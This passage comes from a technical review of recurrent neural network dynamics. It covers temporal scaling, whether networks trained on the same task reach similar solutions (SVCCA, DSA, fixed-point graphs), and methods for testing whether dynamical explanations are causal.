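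Noise in the first pattern had the opposite effect. It quickly disrupted the direct networks by pushing the state into the wrong basin of attraction, while the indirect and limit-cycle networks tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the pattern. The test added noise to the stimulus, so it does not show how well a slowly drifting state would withstand noise during the delay.

### Changing the speed along one path

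A network that always waits for the same interval needs only one speed. In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, Wang, Narain and colleagues (2017) studied how a brain or a network can vary its speed. They trained monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before moving, depending on a visual cue. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex had the same pattern of activity for both intervals, stretched or compressed to fit.

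They then trained recurrent networks in which the strength of a constant input specified the interval. A brief pulse started the wait, and the output had to reach a fixed threshold when the interval ended. For each input strength, the trained networks had an initial and a terminal stable fixed point. The pulse pushed the state away from the initial point, and the state then travelled to the terminal point at a speed that depended on the input. Changing the input moved both fixed points, and the path between them, along one direction in hidden-state space, while the path stayed nearly the same in the other directions.

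Stronger inputs made the networks slower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to saturation, which weakens the units' effect on one another. They illustrate it with two units that inhibit each other and receive a common input. A version with tanh units is

du/dt = −u + tanh(I − 2v)

dv/dt = −v + tanh(I − 2u)

The state with u = v = s is a saddle, and the difference between the units grows there at the rate 2(1 − s²) − 1. With no input, s is 0 and the rate is 1. The rate falls to 0.78 with I = 1 and to 0.21 with I = 2. With I = 2, the network therefore takes almost five times as long to leave the saddle as it does without input.

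Saturation can also speed a network up. When feedback almost cancels the leak, a displacement might decay at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If saturation weakens the feedback by a fifth, the rate rises to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Wang and colleagues also use a linear model in which the gain multiplies the whole velocity, so lower gain slows all movement. In a network with a separate leak, the gain affects only the recurrent part, so the effect of lowering it depends on the direction of movement.

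The networks also suggested that, along directions where brain activity does not stretch with the interval, its average level should predict how long the animal waits. The recordings from the medial frontal cortex confirmed this.

The neural state at the start of the wait can also set the speed. In *Flexible Sensorimotor Computations through Rapid Reconfiguration of Cortical Dynamics*, Remington, Narain and colleagues (2018) had monkeys measure an interval of 0.5 to 1 second between two flashes and then reproduce it. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys had to wait 1.5 times as long as the measured interval. No external input specified the measured interval during the wait, so the brain had to store it. The recordings suggest that the neural state at the second flash set the speed within each type of block, while a constant input distinguished the two types.

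The slow-drift equation can include both controls:

dx/dt = x² + y + I

Here y is a value the network measures before the wait and then holds constant, and I is the input. The passage time is π/√(y + I), so each value of y gives a different speed. But adding the same input cannot multiply every interval by 1.5. An input that lengthens a wait of 50 time constants to 75 would make y + I negative for a wait of 100, and the network would never respond. The input has to change the speed by the same factor in every case, for example by changing the gain.

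Remington and colleagues trained two kinds of network on this task. When a constant input specified the multiplier, the trajectories formed two separate groups with similar internal arrangements. When a brief pulse before the first flash specified it, the trajectories formed a single group, ordered by the time to wait. The gap between the trajectories for the two multipliers was at least ten times larger with the constant input. The monkeys' neural activity also formed two separate groups, which supports the idea that the brain uses a constant input, although other mechanisms could also keep the groups apart.

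Speed also affects precision. If noise moves the state a distance δ along its path, the timing error is δ divided by the speed, so halving the speed doubles the error. In *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves with speed*, Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to produce a pattern at different speeds and found that their timing was more precise at faster ones. They then found the same effect in people.

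## How far networks trained on the same task agree

Networks trained on the same task can use different mechanisms. Some networks trained on timing tasks drift past slow points, while others follow a limit cycle. After the same pulse, some of Jarne and Laje's AND networks settled and others oscillated. But networks trained on the 3-bit flip-flop by quite different procedures usually end up with eight memories at the corners of a cube. Researchers often draw conclusions about a task from one trained network, so they need to know when another network would support the same conclusions.

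### 2,880 networks for each task

The main evidence for agreement comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used four architectures: the plain recurrent network, the LSTM, and two other gated designs, the GRU and the UGRNN. They combined each with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 configurations with 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

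The three tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine wave and context-dependent integration. In context-dependent integration, the network received two noisy input streams and a constant cue, and had to output the running total of the stream the cue selected.

The researchers compared the geometry of the activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). They gave two networks the same inputs and kept the principal components that held most of each network's variance. SVCCA then finds weighted sums of one network's components that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, and the average correlation is the similarity score. Rotating or stretching one network's activity does not affect the correlations, but bending it does. Suppose one network stores a value s between −1 and 1 as s, and another stores it as s³. Each state of the first network matches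 exactly one state of the second, but if all values of s are equally common, the correlation is only 0.92.

On all three tasks, SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. By this measure, a trained tanh network could be more similar to untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network. A high SVCCA score between a model and a brain recording is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

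For the flip-flop task, the researchers also turned each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and weighted each arrow between fixed points by the proportion of runs that followed it. In the network of three separate latches, every run from a corner of the cube would return to that corner. About half the runs from a saddle on an edge would end at each of that edge's two corners, and about an eighth of the runs from the centre would end at each of the eight corners.

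The researchers sorted the fixed points by readout value, so that each memory had the same place in every graph, and measured how much the tables of proportions differed. The graphs hardly differed between architectures or activation functions.

The evidence from the other tasks is more mixed. The sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each input level, so their graphs could not differ much. Their eigenvalues are better evidence. In every architecture, they showed a weakly unstable rotation at nearly the target frequency, with small but systematic differences between architectures. The integration networks stored the total along a line of slow points. Their graphs grouped by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. Plain networks integrated along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks used many such directions.

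Two choices in the study favoured agreement. First, the researchers could compare only graphs with the same number of fixed points, so they dropped networks with an unusual number, which were less than 10% of the population. A network with extra saddles could therefore be excluded for differing from the rest. Second, they searched for the best learning rate and related settings separately for each configuration, so the results describe well-tuned networks and leave out any mechanisms that appear mainly at other learning rates.

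Al Mubasher and Awad say the study showed that networks trained on the same task reach dynamically equivalent solutions. That is too broad, since the study covered only three tasks and found differences between networks even on those.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

The graph method requires a list of fixed points for every network. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares the motion of activity directly. Its goal is to detect topological conjugacy. Two systems with updates f and g are conjugate if a continuous, reversible relabelling φ of their states satisfies

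φ(f(h)) = g(φ(h))

Updating a state and then relabelling it must give the same result as relabelling it first and then updating it.

Searching for φ directly is difficult, so DSA approximates each network by a linear system. It joins each recorded state to several earlier ones, which separates moments that look alike but have different histories. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next set of states from the present one. A Jacobian describes motion only near one state, but with enough delays a single matrix can approximate motion throughout the recorded activity. The distance between two networks is

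d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two linear rotators that turn by 30 degrees per step in opposite directions have a distance of 0, because a reflection makes them identical. If one turns by 30 degrees and the other by 40, the distance is about 0.25.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the 3-bit flip-flop, using the same four architectures. Comparing the shapes of their trajectories grouped the networks by architecture. With DSA, the architectures mixed together, and the distances between networks were close to zero. DSA also distinguished three noisy systems whose inputs had been adjusted to give them the same average trajectories: one with two attractors, one with a line of fixed points, and one with a single attractor.

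Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that the DSA distance between two systems does not show whether they are conjugate. The distance can be large for conjugate systems, because the relabelling between them may not correspond to a rotation or reflection. It can also be small for systems that are not conjugate, because a rotation can still align the matrices of some of them.

Two one-unit memories show why a large distance can be misleading:

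h → 0.5h and h → 0.99h

The two updates are conjugate, because raising the size of h to the power 0.0145 while keeping its sign turns the first into the second. Their DSA distance is 0.49. But the first memory loses 97% of its value in five steps, while the second loses only 5%. How long a value lasts is crucial in a memory task, so conjugacy alone is too loose a standard for saying that two networks work the same way.

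Godara and colleagues suggest searching only among alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. Their method recognised conjugate systems that DSA did not, but they tested it with a family of relabellings that included the correct one. In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) instead learn a nonlinear change of coordinates that aligns the trajectories of two models. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA also does not account for how inputs affect the dynamics, so two similar networks can appear different if they receive different inputs.

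### Different mechanisms under identical settings

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, argue that networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. Their first example is a two-unit network whose state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after 10 time units. They trained 10,000 randomly initialised copies and found three kinds of solution. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle passing near it, and some passed through the target on the way back to zero.

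The task allows this variety because it fixes only two numbers at a single moment, while the network has four recurrent weights. Two conditions on four weights leave roughly a two-dimensional family of solutions. Turner and colleagues found that a plane in the space of weights accounted for 94% of the variation among the trained networks. Some solutions formed a continuous region of this plane, while others lay in separate regions. Even within the continuous region, networks could lie on opposite sides of a bifurcation.

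They then trained 400 plain networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In delayed discrimination, the network had to compare the heights of two pulses. Some networks stored the first height at slow points and others in limit cycles, although they were trained with identical settings. Because the delay before the second pulse varied, the pulse reached oscillating networks at different points in their cycles, but they still answered correctly.

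In interval reproduction, two pulses marked an interval of 20 to 50 steps, and the network had to respond once the same interval had passed after the second pulse. Some networks used separate paths for measuring and reproducing the interval, while others used one path for both. In the single-path networks, the first pulse started the state moving towards the response, and the second shifted it to a point from which it would reach the response at the right time. These networks performed well in training, but if the second pulse came much later than usual, they responded before it arrived.

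To classify the networks, Turner and colleagues ran them for much longer than a trial and gave them pulses at times not used in training. They then merged states that had the same output and the same past and future under each input. This produced a graph of what the network would do next, which could describe changing activity as well as fixed points. For each task, the 400 networks produced only a few different graphs. Activity from ordinary trials partly predicted which graph a network had.

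Networks trained on other tasks also agree in some respects and differ in others. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found that only some training runs stored numbers in the phase of an oscillation. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the networks switched between beta and gamma rhythms in different ways from run to run, but the units producing theta remained largely separate in most runs.

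### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024) measured how the variety among networks trained on the same task depends on the task and on training. They trained 3,400 networks on the flip-flop, sine-wave, delayed-discrimination and path-integration tasks. In path integration, the network must track a position from its speed and direction of movement.

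They used DSA to compare the dynamics. To compare recurrent weights, they matched the units of two networks as well as possible before measuring the difference, because renumbering units changes the weight matrix but not the computation. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and measured how much the errors varied between networks. This measure can miss differences, because two networks with equally large errors may fail in different ways.

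| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More varied | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | More varied | More varied |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's activity instead of reusing the patterns that its random initial weights already produce. Strong feature learning moves the weights further from their starting values, which may be why different networks' weights end up further apart even as their dynamics become more similar. It also made networks overfit the training trials, so their behaviour on longer trials varied more from network to network, even though their dynamics on ordinary trials were more similar.

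The effect of network size on agreement depends on how researchers enlarge the network. When Huang, Singh and colleagues kept the strength of feature learning constant, larger networks were more alike. With standard training, a larger network tends to rely more on its initial random activity, which can make the dynamics vary more between networks.

Networks trained on harder versions of a task had more similar dynamics, whether the researchers added channels, lengthened the delay or required an additional output. This supports Cao and Yamins's proposal that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. But part of the effect could come from the measurement, because DSA used the same settings for every version of a task. When a network had more channels, a linear model of the same size had to describe more complicated activity.

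### Solutions that ordinary training does not find

Repeating training with different random seeds shows which solutions it usually finds, but other solutions may also work. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for these in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained one network normally, then trained a second with a penalty that grew with how well a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the second's. They penalised a third network for similarity to both.

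The penalty measures how well the second network's activity predicts the first's. If it measured the reverse, the second network could keep the usual mechanism and avoid the penalty by adding a lot of unrelated activity. The researchers also excluded activity along the readout directions, because any two networks that solve the task must agree there.

The comparison group had 40 ordinary networks per task, trained from ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. On context-dependent integration, all 40 developed the usual lines of slow points. The penalised networks stored the running total in oscillating activity instead. The fixed points found in these networks were unstable, and activity did not move along them as the total changed.

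On the flip-flop task, one penalised network had no fixed points that stabilised its outputs. The other had an unstable fixed point at each corner of the cube. Both kept their outputs close to the correct values, with slight but noticeable errors. In a third task, ordinary networks stored an angle as a position on a ring of fixed points, while a penalised network stored it in activity that kept rotating.

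Ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions. But when noise was strong, one penalised network was moderately better at integration and the flip-flop. On the angle task, another was much better when the noise was strong and the memory period long, but much worse when the memory period was short. The alternatives therefore differed in substance from the usual solution, although Qian and Pehlevan tested only two on each task.

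Huang and colleagues also found that walks through weight space, when steered towards greater difference, changed the form of a flip-flop network's activity much more than training from a different random seed did. They compared 131 networks, ten of them trained from independent seeds. The undirected walk that lost all eight fixed points remained at a DSA distance typical of two separately trained networks. If the separately trained networks kept their fixed points, as the starting networks did, the DSA distance barely reflected the change in mechanism.

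### How training selects simple dynamics

In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) study how a solution is selected in a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A linear network receives a brief pulse of height z and must output z after a delay τ. Nothing constrains the output at any other time.

If the network stores the pulse along one direction with recurrent weight α, activity along that direction decays at the rate 1 − α. The input weight must then be e^((1−α)τ) to give the correct output after a delay of τ time constants. For a delay of 10 time constants, this is about 22,000 with no recurrence and about 1 when α is close to 1. The solution with the smallest weights is therefore a single direction along which activity hardly decays. Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent starting from small weights finds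 a similar solution.

When activity has to stay low, a different mechanism works better. Total activity can be measured as the squared activity summed over all units and integrated over time. For a pulse of height 1 and a delay of 10, the best single direction has a total activity of about 27. A chain of 100 units, like the one that can time a response, can reduce this to about 0.3 by amplifying the signal just before the output is due. But the chain needs much larger recurrent weights, and the networks with the lowest activity were also the most sensitive to noise. A brain that has to save energy might therefore use such a chain, even though gradient descent rarely finds one.

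In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, Turner and Barak examined how networks come to share attractors between tasks. They gave each task its own inputs and outputs, so nothing forced the network to use the same states for two tasks. When they scored only the active task's output, the attractors in nearly all networks overlapped so much that a linear classifier could not separate them. When they also required the inactive output to stay at zero, the attractors separated.

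The sharing follows from the order of events in training. At first, only the zero state is stable. Training on one task then creates a stable state elsewhere, and inputs from the other task start leading there too. If the second readout can produce the right answer from the same attractor, the error falls without the network having to form another. Turner and Barak also took networks with separate attractors and retrained them under the conditions that normally lead to sharing. The attractors stayed separate, even with added noise. The bias toward sharing therefore affects which solution a network reaches first, but does not move it away from a more complicated solution that already works.

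Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, trained a network to make starting states on either side converge to two different fixed points and those in the middle converge to a closed orbit. The network learned the fixed points at around training step 8,800, but the error on the orbit stayed high for much longer. The network eventually learned the orbit too, so a lack of capacity does not explain the delay.

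They attribute the delay to how gradient descent behaves near a bifurcation. In a direction where each step multiplies a small activity by 1 + μ, the derivative of the activity with respect to μ after 25 steps is 25 times the starting activity when μ is zero. In a direction where each step halves the activity, the same derivative is about 0.0000015 times the starting activity. A weight change that affects the first direction therefore changes the trajectory far more, and the gradient becomes concentrated in that direction.

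Let a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly movement in that direction affects the fixed-point and orbit errors. Gradient descent then changes the two errors at rates proportional to

−a₁(a₁ + a₂) and −a₂(a₁ + a₂)

If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is −1, the rates are −6 and +2, so the total error falls while the orbit error rises. Hazelden and Shea-Brown saw this pattern when the network acquired its fixed points. Their approximation usually predicted which error would rise and which would fall, but it was less accurate at some events where other directions also mattered.

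They then corrected the gradient along the few directions that dominated it. Correcting three directions removed the large jumps in the error, but correcting only one did not. This supports their explanation, but they did not show that these three directions were the ones involved in forming the fixed points and the orbit. The experiment also does not show that networks always learn fixed points before orbits, because the order could depend on the starting weights and on how strongly each part of the task contributes to the error.

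### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Turner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2019 study to the choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs. The tasks differ in how much they constrain the hidden state. In the flip-flop task, the output must stay constant between pulses that come at unpredictable times, so a state that hardly moves is a natural solution. A timing task requires the state to move, but usually doesn't constrain it after the response.

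Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks and Huang and colleagues' walks show that networks can perform even the flip-flop by mechanisms other than fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found strong agreement because they sampled networks that gradient descent had trained from random weights, so their result is good evidence only about what that procedure finds. Someone who expects to find the cube in a brain therefore has to assume that the brain's way of learning favours it too.

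Networks trained on the same task can agree in some properties and differ in others. Flip-flop networks with different weights and differently shaped activity can have the same graph of fixed points, and two timing networks can have different graphs even if they give the same outputs on every training trial. A claim that networks agree is therefore informative only if it specifies which properties they share and under which inputs.

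Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, similarly argue that solutions for controlling movement that behave alike in one setting may be interchangeable or may work differently, and that only a new setting can show which. One new setting may not be enough. They cite two crab stomach circuits that behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differed under another. Suitable tests for trained networks include longer delays, stronger noise and unfamiliar combinations of pulses.

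A researcher who examines only a few networks can miss a rare mechanism. If a mechanism appears in 10% of training runs, the chance of missing it is 35% with ten networks and 4% with thirty. More seeds will not reveal a mechanism that ordinary training never reaches, so the researcher has to search for it deliberately.

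## Testing whether the dynamical account is causal

The usual conclusion of a fixed-point analysis is that a network stores its answer at certain attractors and crosses certain borders to move between them. This conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs its own test: these structures exist, the network's activity passes near them, and its output depends on them.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
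|---|---|---|
| The structure exists | Start the network from many states around it, with the input held constant | The states do not move as the eigenvalues predict |
| Activity passes near it | Measure the distance in the full hidden-state space on ordinary trials | The distance is too large for the linearization to hold |
| The output depends on it | Displace the state, change the weights or substitute a reduced model | The output changes no more than in a control |

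A trained network can have a fixed point that explains little about how it performs its task. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. Without input, activity always converged to a single fixed point. During the task, random noise input kept the activity circulating between slow regions with different outputs. Linearizing around the fixed point could not explain this switching.

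### Displacing the state and changing the weights

The most direct test is to pause a trial, move the hidden state a chosen distance along a chosen direction, and let the network continue. Suppose a pulse in the three-latch memory has just brought the first unit to 0.05, slightly past the border between two memories. Lowering that unit by 0.1 sends the network back to the old memory, while moving the second unit by 0.1 has no lasting effect. Without the second displacement as a control, the first might show only that the network is sensitive to any disturbance.

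*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) includes such a control. An agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 if it started from a hidden state that had already converged. Randomising all but the directions that a correlation analysis ranked highest kept the time at about 50 steps, while randomising only those top directions returned it to about 250. The top directions were therefore both necessary and sufficient for the fast solution.

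Backpropagation gives the derivative of a later output with respect to each unit's present activity. These derivatives can be used to calculate the effect of a small displacement in any direction, without testing each direction separately. Large displacements still need a simulation, and they can move the state into regions it never visits during the task, where the response may reveal little about normal operation.

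Changing the weights tests whether a particular eigenvalue matters. Let r be an eigenvector of W, and let l be the corresponding left eigenvector, which satisfies lᵀW = λlᵀ, scaled so that lᵀr = 1. Replacing W by

W − ε r lᵀ

lowers that eigenvalue by ε and leaves the others unchanged. In an AND network that oscillates after a single pulse, applying this correction to both members of the complex pair could bring their modulus below 1. If the oscillation continued, the pair's instability at rest would not be necessary for it.

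Researchers can also use the account to predict how the network will respond to inputs and durations absent from training, and then run the network to check. For example, if a stored value decays by 1% per step, it should halve in about 69 steps, even if training trials lasted only 20. Jarne's second-pulse tests also used inputs that the network had not been trained on.

### Replacing the network with switching linear systems

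If fixed points and their linearizations explain a computation, they should be able to perform it without the original network. Sussillo and Barak replaced the moving-average network with a substitute that used the linearization around the nearest slow point at each step, but it reproduced the computation only roughly. The nearest slow point can be a poor choice even for the one-unit latch. When the latch's activity is 0.44, its true next value is 0.58. Linearizing at the nearest fixed point, 0.859, predicts 0.69, while linearizing at 0 gives a closer prediction of 0.66.

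Smith and colleagues train a second network to choose the point. Their model, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, has its own state a and updates it as follows.

1. The second network, called the expansion network, receives the present state a(t) and returns a point e.
2. The program computes the recurrent network's Jacobian J at e, and a matrix B that describes how small input changes affect the next state there.
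3. It applies the linear update a(t+1) = e + J(a(t) − e) + B(x(t) − x*), where x* is the constant input used to define the fixed points.
4. It returns to the first step with the new state, which may lead to a different e.

Training adjusts the recurrent and expansion networks together to minimise a weighted sum of four terms: the recurrent network's task error, the linear model's task error, the squared distance that the expansion point e moves in one update of the recurrent network, and the squared distance between the two models' states. For the 3-bit memory, the weights were 3, 1, 100 and 10, respectively. The large third weight pushes the expansion points towards true fixed points.

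The researchers compared this model with ordinary linearization on the 3-bit memory and context-dependent integration tasks, using ten random initializations for each method. The switching model had a much smaller relative error, even though it ran through whole 25-step trials on its own while ordinary linearization had to predict only one step at a time.

Training the two models together can change the recurrent network, so this result does not show that switching linear systems describe an ordinary trained network equally well. On the memory task, the jointly trained network had eight marginally stable points instead of the usual stable corners and saddles, each point typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The same happened when joint training started from an ordinary network that had already learned the task. Each channel received a new value on two-thirds of the steps,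 so the network rarely had to hold a bit for long and did not need a strongly attracting state. Testing an existing network would require freezing its weights and training only the expansion network.

The model does explain how the jointly trained network selects inputs. If l is the left eigenvector of a slow direction, an input that displaces the state by δ has a lasting effect proportional to lᵀδ. At each of the eight points, lᵀδ was close to zero for every pulse that repeated a stored bit and clearly non-zero for every pulse that had to flip one. The integration network's solution was much the same with or without joint training, and its l was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input.

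### Which parts of the weight matrix are necessary

In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a trained weight matrix a network needs. They trained 20 networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and 20 on the sine-wave task. Fewer than ten principal components explained over 95% of the variance in activity, but the weight matrices were high-dimensional.

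Simplifying such a matrix by keeping only the components with the largest singular values worked badly. In one example network per task, recovering the original performance required 88 components for integration and 86 for the sine wave. Adding a component could even make performance worse. One integration network worked with 60 components, but with 61 it gave the same answer on trials that required opposite choices. The extra component had changed the motion only near the start of the trial, where the two trajectories separate.

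Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on motion. Removing a unit vector a from the matrix gives

Ŵ = W − a aᵀW

In their networks, the state is each unit's summed input, and r = tanh(state) is its activity. For a simulation step of length δ, the removal changes the next state by (δ/τ)|aᵀWr|. This change is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that moment. The operative column dimensions are the directions in which the vectors Wr, collected from many states along ordinary trajectories, are largest. A similar procedure for the activity that the matrix receives gives the row dimensions.

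| Task | Column dimensions needed | Row dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave | 29 | 41 |

About 85 of the 100 column directions were therefore unnecessary for integration, and 71 for the sine wave. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a reduced network counted as matching the original if its error was at most four times the original's. But the reduced networks also reproduced the full hidden-state trajectories, which is stronger evidence than matching the output alone.

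Removing a direction is different from deleting connections. A matrix whose columns span only 15 dimensions can still connect every unit to every other, so this result is compatible with Jarne and Laje's finding that AND networks failed after losing 20% of their connections. The necessary directions also depend on which states the researcher samples. Reduced networks based on randomly chosen states were much worse, and dimensions found in one context of the integration task worked poorly in the other.

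### Low variance and high influence

Directions with little variance can still strongly affect the output. Qian and Pehlevan show how this happens in the stimulus-recall task from the previous section, where a linear network must output the height of a pulse after a delay τ. They look for the network that minimises

E_x + λ(|W|² + |b|²)

while giving the correct output at time τ. E_x is the total activity, measured as before, b holds the input weights, and |W|² is the sum of squared recurrent weights. The readout weights have a fixed length, since otherwise a network could reduce its activity indefinitely by enlarging them.

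The two solutions already described lie at opposite extremes of λ. For delays of at least one time constant, a large λ favours the single, barely decaying direction, which then coincides with the readout direction. As λ approaches zero, the amplifying chain becomes nearly optimal. No network with N units can reduce E_x below τ/N, and a long chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit. For intermediate λ, a simplified calculation gives a best chain length proportional to λ^(−1/4), so the best length doubles when λ falls by a factor of 16.

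In a chain of three units that updates in steps, each unit excites only the next, with a weight of 5, and the third is the output. To recall a value of 1, the input sets the first unit to 0.04, which drives the second to 0.2 and then the third to 1. Across trials that store 1 or −1 equally often, the third unit has 96% of the variance and the first only 0.15%. But adding 0.04 to the first unit at the first step changes the final output by 1, while adding 0.04 to the third unit at that step does not change that output. A plot of the leading principal component would show the final output but almost none of the earlier activity that stored the value and produced that output.

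Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch between variance and influence in their optimised networks. As λ fell, the weight matrices used more directions, but the activity remained low-dimensional because amplification made the final directions account for most of its variance.

The same analysis explains why these low-activity networks are so sensitive to noise. Let q(t) be the list of effects that a small push to each unit has on the output t time units later, and let E_q be its squared length integrated over time. With independent noise in every unit, the output variance is proportional to this quantity. Qian and Pehlevan prove that

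E_x E_q ≥ τ²

For a pulse of height 1, the sum over units of each unit's state multiplied by its influence on the output must equal 1 throughout the delay. Smaller activity therefore requires larger influence. For a delay of 10 time constants, the best single direction has an E_q of 10, while a chain that reduces E_x to 0.3 must have an E_q of at least 333.

When a penalty on E_q is added, the networks keep more activity during the delay, and the dimensionality of the activity grows with that of the weights. The extra directions become visible in the variance, so the mismatch is most misleading when training minimises activity without accounting for noise.

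The trade-off also appeared in tanh networks that had to remember one of two values and hold the output for a short period. Networks with small weights used two stable fixed points. Below a critical λ, these fixed points disappeared, and activity followed precisely timed transients that were more sensitive to noise. The exact inequality no longer applied, but E_q still rose as activity fell, roughly in inverse proportion.

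Qian and Pehlevan then trained networks to reproduce one projection of activity recorded from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember "left" or "right". They displaced the state along directions that separated the two choices, and along the leading components of the remaining activity. Displacements along these components flipped the choice more often in networks with lower activity. Networks trained with noise and intermediate values of λ best matched the recordings, in which low-variance directions also had a large influence. Networks with λ at either extreme poorly predicted the later part of the response, which they had not been trained on.

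These results concern tasks with a single remembered variable. Since gradient descent rarely produces amplifying chains, the leading components are probably more reliable in ordinary trained memory networks than in a brain that keeps its activity low. In a trained network, the influence is easy to calculate by backpropagation, so there is little reason to infer it from variance.

### Recovering dynamics from activity alone

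Neuroscientists usually have recordings of activity but not the weights, so they often fit a recurrent network to the recordings and analyse the fitted network. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) introduced LINT, which fits a low-rank network to the activity of each recorded unit. They first tested it on 512-unit low-rank networks with known weights.

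| Task | Activity explained (R²) | Correlation of weights | Correlation of effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Working memory | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Context-dependent decision making | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The effective weights leave out parts of the matrix that, in the theory of low-rank networks, do not affect the dynamics. LINT recovered the effective weights well on three tasks. In delayed match-to-sample, where the network compares two stimuli separated by a delay, LINT explained the most activity but recovered the effective weights least well. A close fit to activity therefore does not guarantee the correct weights.

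LINT also simplified networks trained without a rank limit. A rank-1 network could reproduce the activity of a network trained on context-dependent decisions, whereas directly reducing the rank of the original network's weight matrix required keeping rank 4 or 5, and more for some training settings. The fitted network had two groups of units that the context cues affected differently, and silencing either group impaired decisions in only one context. Valente and colleagues then silenced the corresponding units in the original network and found the same impairments. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the fitted network predicted the effects of silencing even though it was fitted only to normal activity.

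They had no such test for their monkey recordings. Rank-1 networks explained 66% of the variance in held-out task conditions for one monkey and 57% for the other, but they assumed in these fits that the recorded area generated the choice. If the choice came from another area, a recurrent network fitted to the recordings might still learn to generate it.

*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to generate the recurrent weights of another. For each trial, it learns a short list of numbers, which the first network converts into a low-rank weight matrix. All trials share the first network but can have different dynamics. JEDI achieved an R² of 0.94 on activity from a network that had to remember a direction. The fitted network's fixed points resembled those of the original, including an approximate ring of states for the remembered directions.

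Another test shows that a fitted model can attribute the effects of input to recurrence. Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 hertz and fitted JEDI to its activity. As the input frequency rose, the eigenvalues of the fitted weights spread along the imaginary axis, a pattern that did not appear in a version without the rank limit. The researchers count this as a success because the eigenvalues reflected the rhythm. But the rhythm came from the external input, while JEDI's fitted networks receive no such input and must generate the rhythm themselves, so the eigenvalues identify its frequency correctly but not its source.

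### Recording only some of the neurons

Recordings normally include only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two networks that keep a running total of their input. One stored the total along a line of nearly fixed points, and the other passed it along a chain. The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five variables.

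Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to have a line attractor, with the longest time constant more than 64 times the next longest. This was wrong for the chain, because every eigenvalue of its weight matrix is zero.

Two neurons are enough to show how the error arises:

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂ + noise

dz₂/dt = −z₂ + noise

Neither neuron excites itself, so activity in each decays with a time constant of 1. Suppose a researcher records only z₁. The hidden neuron's slow fluctuations make z₁ change more slowly, so the best single-neuron fit gives z₁ a self-excitation of 1/3 and a time constant of 1.5. Adding a third neuron that drives the second raises the fitted self-excitation to 0.47. As the chain gets longer, this value approaches 1, and the recorded neuron seems to have its own memory.

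Pushing z₁ directly would reveal the error, because the disturbance would decay with a time constant of 1 rather than 1.5. Qian and colleagues also recommend direct perturbations for checking a supposed attractor, since recording the same neurons for longer would not remove the error.

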